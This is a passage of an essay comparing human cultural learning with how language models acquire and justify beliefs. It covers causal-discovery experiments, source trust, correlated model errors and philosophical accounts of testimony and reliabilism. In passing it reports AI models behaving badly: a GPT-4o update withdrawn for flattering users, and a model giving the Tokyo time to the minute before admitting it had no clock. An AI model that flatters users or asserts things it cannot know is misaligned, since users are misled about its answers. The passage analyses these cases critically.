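In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and with adults who could choose their own trials. They renamed the blickets "nexioms" to make the task less familiar. The table shows how often each solver identified both the right objects and the right rule.

| Solver | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
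| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models fall short of the best human explorers on AND rules, but no model could have beaten those people on accuracy because the study selected them for having found the complete answer. GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules, and its successful AND runs took about as many tests as people's (10.4 against 11.2). Its lead is less certain than it looks because the 24 runs covered six arrangements four times each at a temperature of 0, where repeats add little information.

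No document contained the answer to these puzzles, so GPT-5 learned something new by testing. It may have learned how to test from published papers, but people learn methods from teachers too. The result weakens the claim that such systems only pass on what people have said, although the 2023 preprint's subtitle allowed for this with "cannot (yet)". It doesn't show that GPT-5 matches a four-year-old, because the human participants were all adults. It also doesn't show how much transmission alone can teach. Yiu and colleagues had in mind using models to measure that, but developers now train models with rewards as well as text, so the effect of transmission can't be isolated.

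### Choosing a teacher or absorbing a corpus

A girl learning to prepare manioc watches her mother or a respected neighbour and ignores most other people. Pretraining has no equivalent step, because the loss counts every token in the collection, whoever wrote it. Developers filter pages and repeat some sources more than others, but the filters that researchers have examined selected pages mainly by subject and style.

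However, a model can absorb a text without believing it, because it can learn to discount an unreliable source, as the experiment with randomly tagged definitions showed. People can choose whom to copy before they learn, while a model learns from all its training text and at best discounts some of it later. Discounting can work as well as choosing, or better, if the text reveals who is reliable, but ordinary web pages often don't reveal this.

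### Seeing success or reading about it

Success bias depends on seeing how people fare. A model mostly learns from what people chose to report, and people are more likely to report some outcomes than others. Suppose that 100 people with sore hands try a stretching exercise and 30 get better. If 27 of those 30 write about it online, and 14 of the other 70 do, then 66% of the reports describe a success, whereas someone who watched all 100 people would have seen 30% get better.

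Few people watch all 100. They hear about the neighbour who recovered, and they read the same posts a model does. A model also reads clinical trials, which include the people who didn't improve, so its sources on medical questions may be better than a villager's. Human learners have the advantage when they can see and compare results directly, as in the network game with machine players. Reinforcement learning gives a model similar information about its own attempts, but only for tasks that a developer can score.

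### Who pays for a mistake

A cook who prepares manioc badly usually eats it herself, but when an AI assistant gives bad advice, the user bears the consequences. Pretraining penalises a model only for failing to predict what a writer wrote, even when the writer is wrong. The developer may also face consequences for bad advice, as when complaints about flattery led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update within days, but those complaints were about advice people had noticed and disliked.

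Having a personal stake in a belief protects people from error less than it might seem to. Harm corrects a false belief when it comes soon and has an obvious cause, but chronic cyanide poisoning from food develops slowly and its cause is hard to see. A program test fails soon after the mistake and the cause is clear, so a model that trains on code gets better correction there than most people get about diet.

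### Checking for oneself

The nexiom study also shows how much people gain from acting. Each of 102 further participants watched one active participant's trials and so saw the same evidence. Another 102 proposed their own trials but received the results of someone else's. The figures below are for AND rules.

| | Identified the right objects | Identified the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose trials and saw their results | 69% | 82% |
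| Watched another person's trials | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed trials but got another person's results | 12% | 57% |

The comparison between the first two groups is the most useful because both saw the same evidence. Active participants must therefore have gained something from fitting each trial to the explanation they were considering. The last group's low scores are harder to interpret, since getting results that don't belong to the trial you just proposed could confuse anyone.

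Pretraining resembles learning by watching, on an enormous scale. A model connected to tools can also run trials, and GPT-5 evidently ran good ones. Samiei and colleagues add that, unlike people, models did not consistently benefit from choosing their own trials. One possible reason is that the models chose badly. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies confirmation bias in this setting by having models alternate between guesses and tests for 45 turns and counting how many tests go against the current guess.

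A person who figures out how a machine works remembers the answer the next day. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't carry what it discovers in one conversation into the next unless a memory feature stores it or developers later train the model on it.

### How children decide whom to trust

Children begin judging whose information to trust early. In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) had a familiar and an unfamiliar teacher give 61 children conflicting names and uses for novel objects. At first, three-, four- and five-year-olds all trusted the familiar teacher more. After the children watched one teacher misname everyday things, the three-year-olds' preference hardly changed, but the four- and five-year-olds' did. The five-year-olds in particular lost trust in a familiar teacher who had been wrong.

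This test distinguishes trusting a source for its standing from trusting it for its track record, using familiarity in place of prestige. The tag experiment showed that models can learn from a source's track record, but a second copy of a claim can reverse their preferences between sources.

Comparing a five-year-old's best test with a model's worst is unfair. Children also trust people for poor reasons, as the three-year-olds did, and the informants in these experiments make errors about objects the children already know. If a model followed the source with the better record, even against a more prestigious one, this difference between children and models would largely disappear.

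### What nobody writes down

Much of what a manioc cook knows is physical skill and sensory judgment, such as how finely to grate, how hard to squeeze, and how the mash should smell after two days. Her daughter learns by standing next to her. Yiu and colleagues note that children copy selectively. They tend to leave out apparent mistakes and failed attempts, but they also reproduce some unnecessary details, and psychologists disagree about how to reconcile the two.

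A model learns about such skills only if someone describes or films them. Anthropologists have described manioc processing, so models can list its steps, but a written recipe tends to leave out whatever its author took for granted. Training data also draws mostly on mainstream Western culture and English-language media, as Sahin observes in an essay on cultural evolution, so a practice can be common knowledge in one region and almost absent from the data.

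Video and robotics could narrow the gap. GPT-4o did about as well on the tool problems with pictures of the objects (83.3%) as with their names (81.3%), but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 75.3% with names to 47.3% with pictures, so access to images does not guarantee that a model can use them. The cucumber problem suggests that touch may matter too. But most disputed claims like the knuckle one are about things people write down, and for those the gap is small.

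### Many learners or a few models

If each of 1,000 villages independently has a 5% chance of losing the two-day wait from its manioc recipe, about 50 will lose it, and people there can see that neighbours who still wait stay healthier. If all 1,000 instead rely on one model with the same 5% chance of leaving out the step, the expected number of villages in error is still 50, but either all of them lose the wait or none does. If all of them lose it, people can't discover the mistake by comparing themselves with neighbours who still wait.

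Using several models helps only if their errors differ. Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. People share errors too, as the knuckle claim shows, but they don't all learn from the same teachers.

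Farrell and colleagues consider this kind of uniformity a real risk, because models are most accurate in the situations that are most common in their training data. As a remedy, they suggest building groups of models with different perspectives that debate one another. The experiments in which models followed wrong majorities suggest that such debates would need careful design.

One clear benefit of centralisation is that a developer can correct one model for everybody, while a health ministry that wants to restore the missing step must reach 50 villages one at a time. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update after three days, much faster than human traditions change. But someone has to notice the error first, and the independent villages were better at noticing errors.

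### Testing the seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, go further than the cultural-technology view. They divide human judgement into seven stages, match each to a stage in a language model, and argue that the two differ fundamentally at every stage. Their perspective article relies on other people's measurements, which support some of the seven claims far better than others.

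| Fault line | Claim about models | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | They start from text, without perception or social experience | A difference in design, plus tests of sarcasm and emotion |
| Parsing | They cut text into tokens without understanding the situation | A difference in design, plus examples of errors from tokenisation |
| Experience | They have word associations in place of memories and intuitive physics | Measured in part, with tests of physics and of other people's beliefs |
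| Motivation | They have no goals and do not care about truth | Asserted |
| Causality | They follow correlations and build no causal models | Measured, but newer results conflict with it |
| Metacognition | They cannot monitor uncertainty or withhold judgement | Asserted, and contradicted by measurements |
| Value | Their judgements carry no commitments or stakes | Asserted |

Some of the comparisons Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw between people and models are uneven. To illustrate grounding, they describe a model that misses a threat in a transcript which a person would have heard in the speaker's voice, but a person who had only the transcript might miss it too. The relevant evidence is the research they cite in which models still recognised sarcasm less well than people. For parsing, they compare the end result of human perception, a structured understanding of a scene, with tokenisation,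 the first step in a model's processing. Tokenisation does cause errors, for instance when it splits off a prefix that signals negation, but most of the processing comes afterwards.

On causality, they cite a substantial drop in performance when models had to reason about unseen or hypothetical causal relations. This was a fair summary of many earlier tests. But GPT-5 gave 22 correct solutions out of 24 under an AND rule. Surface associations can't easily explain this result, because the researchers chose the rule and the objects, and the names gave no hint. The weaker models in the same study performed much as the earlier tests would suggest. Causal reasoning therefore seems to vary between models, which we would not expect if a difference from humans were built into all of them.

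The weakest claim is that models "lack metacognition entirely" and must always produce an output. A model must produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know", which withholds a judgement. Damani and colleagues also trained a model to state its confidence accurately, at least on familiar kinds of question. Arguing that this isn't real self-monitoring would require evidence about how models produce these statements of confidence, rather than about what models can do.

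Quattrociocchi and colleagues base all seven on a description of text generation as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens, and they argue that nothing inside the model distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. The description is accurate, but it also fits any other program that writes its output one token at a time, including a calculator that gives the correct next digit a probability of 1 and so always gets the right product. Whether a system can distinguish true from false depends on how it computes the probabilities. Probes of models' activations often separate true statements from false ones, at least for simple facts, though they may be detecting agreement with most of the training text rather than truth.

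The claims about motivation and value are harder to test, because it isn't clear what result would count against them. For motivation, the article cites odd moral verdicts, such as models that rejected harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but accepted torturing one. These show inconsistent judgement, which people display as well. The wider thesis is similarly hard to test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of evidence, and they hold that it persists even when a system's answers are accurate. No improvement in models could then refute the thesis. But it does imply that people who receive a finished answer check less than people who receive a list of documents, which an experiment could test by planting errors in both.

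## Whether a belief acquired by imitation can be justified

A belief can be accurate without being justified. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether knuckle cracking is harmful has an even chance of being right but no justification for the answer, because the coin would have landed the same way whether or not the habit harms joints. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors similarly consider language models' answers defective even when accurate.

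The complaint could be about the model's belief or about the belief of a user who accepts its answer, and either can be justified without the other. Hofweber and colleagues point out that people can learn which animals have passed from tracks in the snow, even though snow has no beliefs. A user may likewise be justified in believing a model's answer even if the model has no justified beliefs, or no beliefs at all.

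### The debunking argument

Debunking arguments attack a belief by explaining where it came from. Applied to language models, the argument is:

1. Training that rewards resemblance to human text, or approval by raters, produced the model's belief.
2. Such training would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. Therefore the belief is unjustified.

The conclusion follows only if a belief is unjustified whenever its source would have produced it regardless of the truth. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, calls such sources "off track" and sets out the general form of the argument. Philosophers have mostly used it against moral intuitions that evolution might explain. One of Kahane's examples is a doting mother who would admire anything her son did. The same applies to an assistant that praises a user's plan but would also have praised the opposite plan.

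On some views, a person who doesn't know that her belief has an off-track source can still be justified in holding it. Kahane argues that on any plausible view she loses that justification once she finds out. So a user who learns how developers train assistants has reason to ask whether premise 2 is true.

He adds that the argument can remove the justification for a belief but can't show that the belief is false. If a model picked up the knuckle claim from repetition alone, that is no reason to think the habit is harmless. A model could have picked up the denial the same way, and then neither answer would be justified.

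The argument also requires that nothing that tracks the truth shaped the belief along with the off-track source. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that casts no doubt on his belief in relativity, because he had reasons for it. Premise 2 therefore needs more support than the fact that the pretraining loss is defined without reference to the world.

A belief first held without good reasons can also gain them later. Suppose a model learned by copying that knuckle cracking is harmless, then finds the X-ray studies in a web search. Its belief is now based on the evidence if it would have changed its answer had the studies found harm, but it is only rationalising if it would have explained away any study that disagreed.

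### Tracking the truth at second hand

The main reply to the argument is that premise 2 is false wherever writers have observed what they describe. A model that copies them then tracks the truth indirectly, as with the capital of Spain. If ethanol boiled at a different temperature, chemists would have written a different number, and a model trained on their text would have learned that number.

Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with evolution supports this reply, and philosophers have defended human common sense in the same way. According to *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism* (Boucher, 2020), Griffiths and Wilkins argue that beliefs which evolved because they were useful can still track the truth.

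The reply works only as far as what people write depends on the facts. This varies between fields, and a little arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose that 80% of the true claims in a field are the majority view, and that 30% of the false ones are. A reader thinks that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then learns that most people in the field believe it. Her new probability should be

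P(true | majority view) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

If appeal alone decides which claims spread, true and false claims become popular equally often. If 80% of each become popular, someone who gave a claim a 50% chance of being true has no reason to change that estimate when she learns that most people believe it.

| What decides which claims spread | True claims that are the majority view | False claims that are the majority view | An even chance becomes | A 10% chance becomes |
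|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers often check | 80% | 30% | 73% | 23% |
| Appeal alone | 80% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Appeal, and false claims have more of it | 40% | 60% | 40% | 7% |

The debunking argument holds for fields like the one in the middle row, where a model that copies the majority would have believed the same things even if they were false. It fails for fields like the one in the top row. Boiling points belong near the top, but the knuckle claim probably belongs lower, since people pass on warnings regardless of what the X-rays show.

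Even in the top row, majority support raises the probability of an evenly balanced claim to only 73%. A model that asserts the claim without qualification therefore sounds surer than it should, unless it has other evidence. Filling in the table also requires finding out which claims are true by some means other than counting opinions, for example by sampling old majority views that researchers later tested.

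### How to describe the process

According to process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know why the process is reliable. A cook can therefore be justified in believing that manioc must be prepared a certain way without knowing that the preparation removes cyanide, and a model could in principle be justified in a belief without having seen an experiment.

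Applying the theory requires identifying the process that produced the belief. In an example with invented figures, a model asserts 1,000 claims, one of which is that mixing bleach with ammonia releases a toxic gas. Justification requires a process that is right at least 90% of the time.

| Description of the process | Claims asserted | True claims | Reliability | Is the bleach belief justified? |
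|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | 1,000 | 780 | 78% | No |
| Predicting text about chemistry | 200 | 190 | 95% | Yes |
| Predicting text about household chemicals | 20 | 13 | 65% | No |
| Predicting text about bleach and ammonia | 1 | 1 | 100% | Yes |

Every description is accurate, but the verdict changes from row to row. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Very narrow descriptions make the theory useless, because a process that covers a single claim is 100% reliable if the claim is true and 0% if it is false. Every true belief would then be justified, including the coin-tosser's. Very broad descriptions group the boiling point of ethanol with the knuckle claim, so both get the same verdict.

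One reasonable way to decide whether two sets of answers come from the same process is to look at how the model works. Answers about laboratory and household chemicals come from one process if the model handles both subjects in the same way, and from two if it imitates careful writers on one and careless writers on the other. The experiments on personas suggest that models distinguish some kinds of writer, but researchers don't yet know which features models use to tell them apart, so nobody can draw the boundaries between processes with confidence.

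A user can reach a sensible degree of trust in an answer without deciding whether the model's own belief is justified. She can check how often the model was right on the narrowest group of similar questions for which she has a decent record of right and wrong answers. If her question is about bleach, a record of 200 chemistry answers is more informative than a record of three answers about bleach, even though the three are more similar to her question. Statisticians make the same compromise between similarity and sample size when they choose which patients to compare a new patient with.

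### Whether a model's answer counts as testimony

People learn most of what they know from being told. David Hume thought a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a speaker, such as experience of how often people of that kind are right. Thomas Reid thought a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has a reason to doubt it.

Small children are a difficulty for Hume, since they have to trust people before they can check anyone's record. Mueller, in *The Transmission of Cumulative Cultural Knowledge*, gives an example that favours Reid. Xandor learns to make a piece of clothing by watching Romy, an expert tailor. Mueller argues that Xandor gains knowledge even if he is a small child with no idea who is an expert, because his beliefs depend on Romy's expertise and not on his opinion of it.

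Trusting a language model by default is harder to defend than trusting a person by default. Reid believed that God had given people a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what they hear. Developers also give assistants tendencies, but preference training partly directs these towards what raters like. An adult who knows this always has a reason to doubt an assistant's answers, so even by Reid's standard she needs evidence of reliability to counter it. A good record on similar questions would be enough, although she would again have to decide which questions count as similar.

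An assistant that has no intentions can't testify in John Greco's sense, however accurate its answers are. In his account, which Mueller discusses, knowledge passes by testimony only if the speaker knows the claim and asserts it intending to share that knowledge, and the hearer understands and shares that intention.

Mueller's example shows why this may matter less than it seems. Romy doesn't know Xandor is watching, so she doesn't intend to teach him, yet he still learns from her. If she were a fraud whose clothes came out right by accident, he would copy her just as readily, and his beliefs would be no better founded than hers. Much the same is true of a model and the chemists whose text it learned from. But Xandor watches one expert, whom the group's customs help him find, whereas a model's answer may combine what experts and everyone else wrote, in proportions the user can't see.

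People can also learn something from an utterance without taking the speaker's word for it. In an example from Jennifer Lackey that Mueller repeats, someone sings "I have an alto voice", and the listener learns from the pitch, not the words, that this is true. A user could treat an answer about knuckle cracking similarly, as a sign of what people commonly write. That inference is safe with a purely pretrained model, but not with an assistant trained to correct common errors.

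*Against Intellectual Autonomy* (Levy, 2023) describes Alessandra Tanesini's distinction between an informant and a mere source of information. An informant must be answerable for what she believes. If a doctor tells a pianist that her habit is harmless, the pianist can ask why and hold the doctor responsible for a careless answer. An assistant can give reasons when asked, but it is doubtful that it can bear responsibility. When it cites Arthritis UK, it directs the user to an organisation that can bear responsibility, but she has to open the page and check that the charity made the claim.

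### Knowledge that depends on bad habits

People gain much of their knowledge by copying others without understanding what they copy. Levy and Alfano argue in *Knowledge From Vice* that some of the best examples of human knowledge are found in cumulative culture, the skills and beliefs that each generation inherits and improves. They argue that people pass these on through habits that philosophers usually call vices. Learners defer to the majority and to prestigious people, and copy steps whose purpose they don't see. Teachers insist on obedience and discourage questions.

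One of their examples is maize. Ordinary cooking does not release the niacin it contains. Indigenous American cooks solved this by adding an alkali, such as ash from the right kind of wood. By the 18th century, maize had become a staple in parts of Europe, but cooks there had not learned the technique, and people developed pellagra, a disease that can cause dementia and death. It later became endemic in the southern United States. Scientists usually blamed an infectious agent in spoiled maize until 1914, when the physician Joseph Goldberger disproved that theory. Many doctors derided his own explanation, and serious outbreaks continued into the 1940s.

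As with manioc, a curious cook who left out the ash might have seen no harm for years, while her obedient neighbour stayed healthy. Children seem inclined towards this kind of obedience. In a 1993 experiment that Levy and Alfano describe, researchers used a rake with its tines down to pull in sweets, many of which slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and got more sweets, but children tended to copy the inefficient method.

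Levy and Alfano still refuse to call these habits virtues. In their view, a person deserves credit for a virtue, and the obedient cook isn't trying to find out what is true. Teachers deserve little more credit, because they often give false reasons for sound practices. In Fiji, people warn pregnant women that eating certain fish could give the child the properties of the fish. The taboo's real function seems to be preventing miscarriages. The false reason is useful because people might otherwise drop a practice that looks pointless.

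#### Objections

Levy and Alfano reject the defense that people choose carefully whom to copy. They argue that the choice is too crude to deserve credit. For example, people buy the watch that a basketball star endorses, and one person repeating a claim persuades them as much as several people making it. The models that switched their preference when a table appeared twice made a similar mistake.

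Mueller thinks copiers deserve more credit than this. A community needs its members to acquire knowledge safely and with little effort, and copying helps them do so when they copy at the right times, such as when they are uncertain or when experimenting would be dangerous. A learner who watches several experts also benefits from their combined experience, and the experts can get on with their work. Experts also deserve some credit for keeping up customs such as working where others can watch.

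Levy's later work moves somewhat closer to this position. In *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, he proposes the term "intellectual interdependence" for the virtue of thinking with others and responding intelligently to what they say, which he distinguishes from servility. In *Response to Commentators*, he also defends the view that people form and keep bad beliefs in largely rational ways. Levy and Mueller therefore seem to disagree partly about which kinds of deference deserve praise. A reliabilist doesn't need to settle this, because a process can be reliable whether or not anyone deserves credit for it.

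A more serious problem is that Levy and Alfano chose examples in which copying worked. The same deference spreads useless and harmful practices, and it may have helped the infection theory of pellagra persist among doctors. Measuring how reliable copying is would require counting the failures as well as the successes. The maize technique and the manioc recipe probably became reliable because people who used them stayed healthier, but the knuckle claim has never been tested in this way.

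Goldman's later work on groups helps explain the difference. Levy and Alfano cite two of his principles. The first is that a group's belief is better justified if more of its members hold justified beliefs. The second is that the method that combines the members' beliefs must have high conditional reliability, meaning it mostly gives true results when it starts from true beliefs. Levy and Alfano think that the rituals and practices that transmit culture satisfy the second principle, but that the individual beliefs behind them are rarely well justified. Pretraining may be similar. A model that copies accurately will give true answers when the text is true, but it will also repeat false claims, such as the knuckle claim.

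Experience also tests what people do more directly than the reasons they give. Suppose a model learns from Fijian accounts that pregnant women should avoid certain fish because the fish would change the child's appearance. Generations have tested the advice with their health, which didn't depend on whether the explanation was true. Imitation can therefore justify the model's belief in the advice without justifying its belief in the explanation, even if both appear in the text equally often.

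### The charge of indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from what he called bullshit. A liar has to keep the truth in mind to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, as long as it makes the right impression. Several papers apply the idea to language models. Deepak (2023) called ChatGPT a "bullshit generator", and Sparrow and Flenady (2025) warned that universities adopting AI writing tools risk making indifference to truth part of the institution.

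DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, reviews these papers and blames preference training. Raters reward answers that are fluent, helpful and polite, so a model learns to sound knowledgeable even when it has no information. In one example from October 2024, a commercial model gave the current time in Tokyo to the minute, and admitted only when questioned that it had no access to a clock. DeVilling attributes this to a reward that is indifferent to truth, and does not claim that the model intended to deceive anyone.

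That last step is too strong. In the studies of preference data, truthfulness improved an answer's chance of winning, though often by less than length or formatting did. Preference training therefore favours truth weakly and unevenly, and most weakly where raters can't check. Developers can also add rewards for verified answers and honest confidence. Hofweber and colleagues' argument that feedback can make truth part of the function of a model's states applies here too, but it has the same weakness, because raters reward what they believe. DeVilling's conceptual paper offers no new measurements, so it can't show how much indifference to truth remains after these kinds of training.

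Indifference to truth also doesn't make a source unreliable. A thermometer has no concern for truth, and the obedient cook has no interest in why she adds ash, but both are worth trusting within limits. Levy and Alfano's argument implies that anyone who rejects model output merely because nothing in the model cares about truth would have to reject much human knowledge too. Indifference is a stronger objection to the idea that a model testifies, because people who take a speaker's word for something normally assume that the speaker cares whether it is true.

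DeVilling's most useful point concerns how models express what they know. Suppose that a model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But if it words every answer as a plain fact, users who believe all 50 will be wrong 15 times, with no warning about which answers to doubt. DeVilling proposes judging answers by a ratio,

Φ = how confident the answer sounds / how well the evidence supports it

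where a value near 1 is ideal and a much higher value means that the model is overreaching.

The difficulty is measuring the evidence. One suggested substitute is how close an answer is to the model's training data, but the knuckle claim is very close to it and would count as well supported. DeVilling acknowledges that fit with the training text is not justification, and leaves the measurement problem open. Until someone solves it, a user who reads a flat assertion can't tell whether the model has a 99% chance of being right or only the 73% that comes from repeating the majority.
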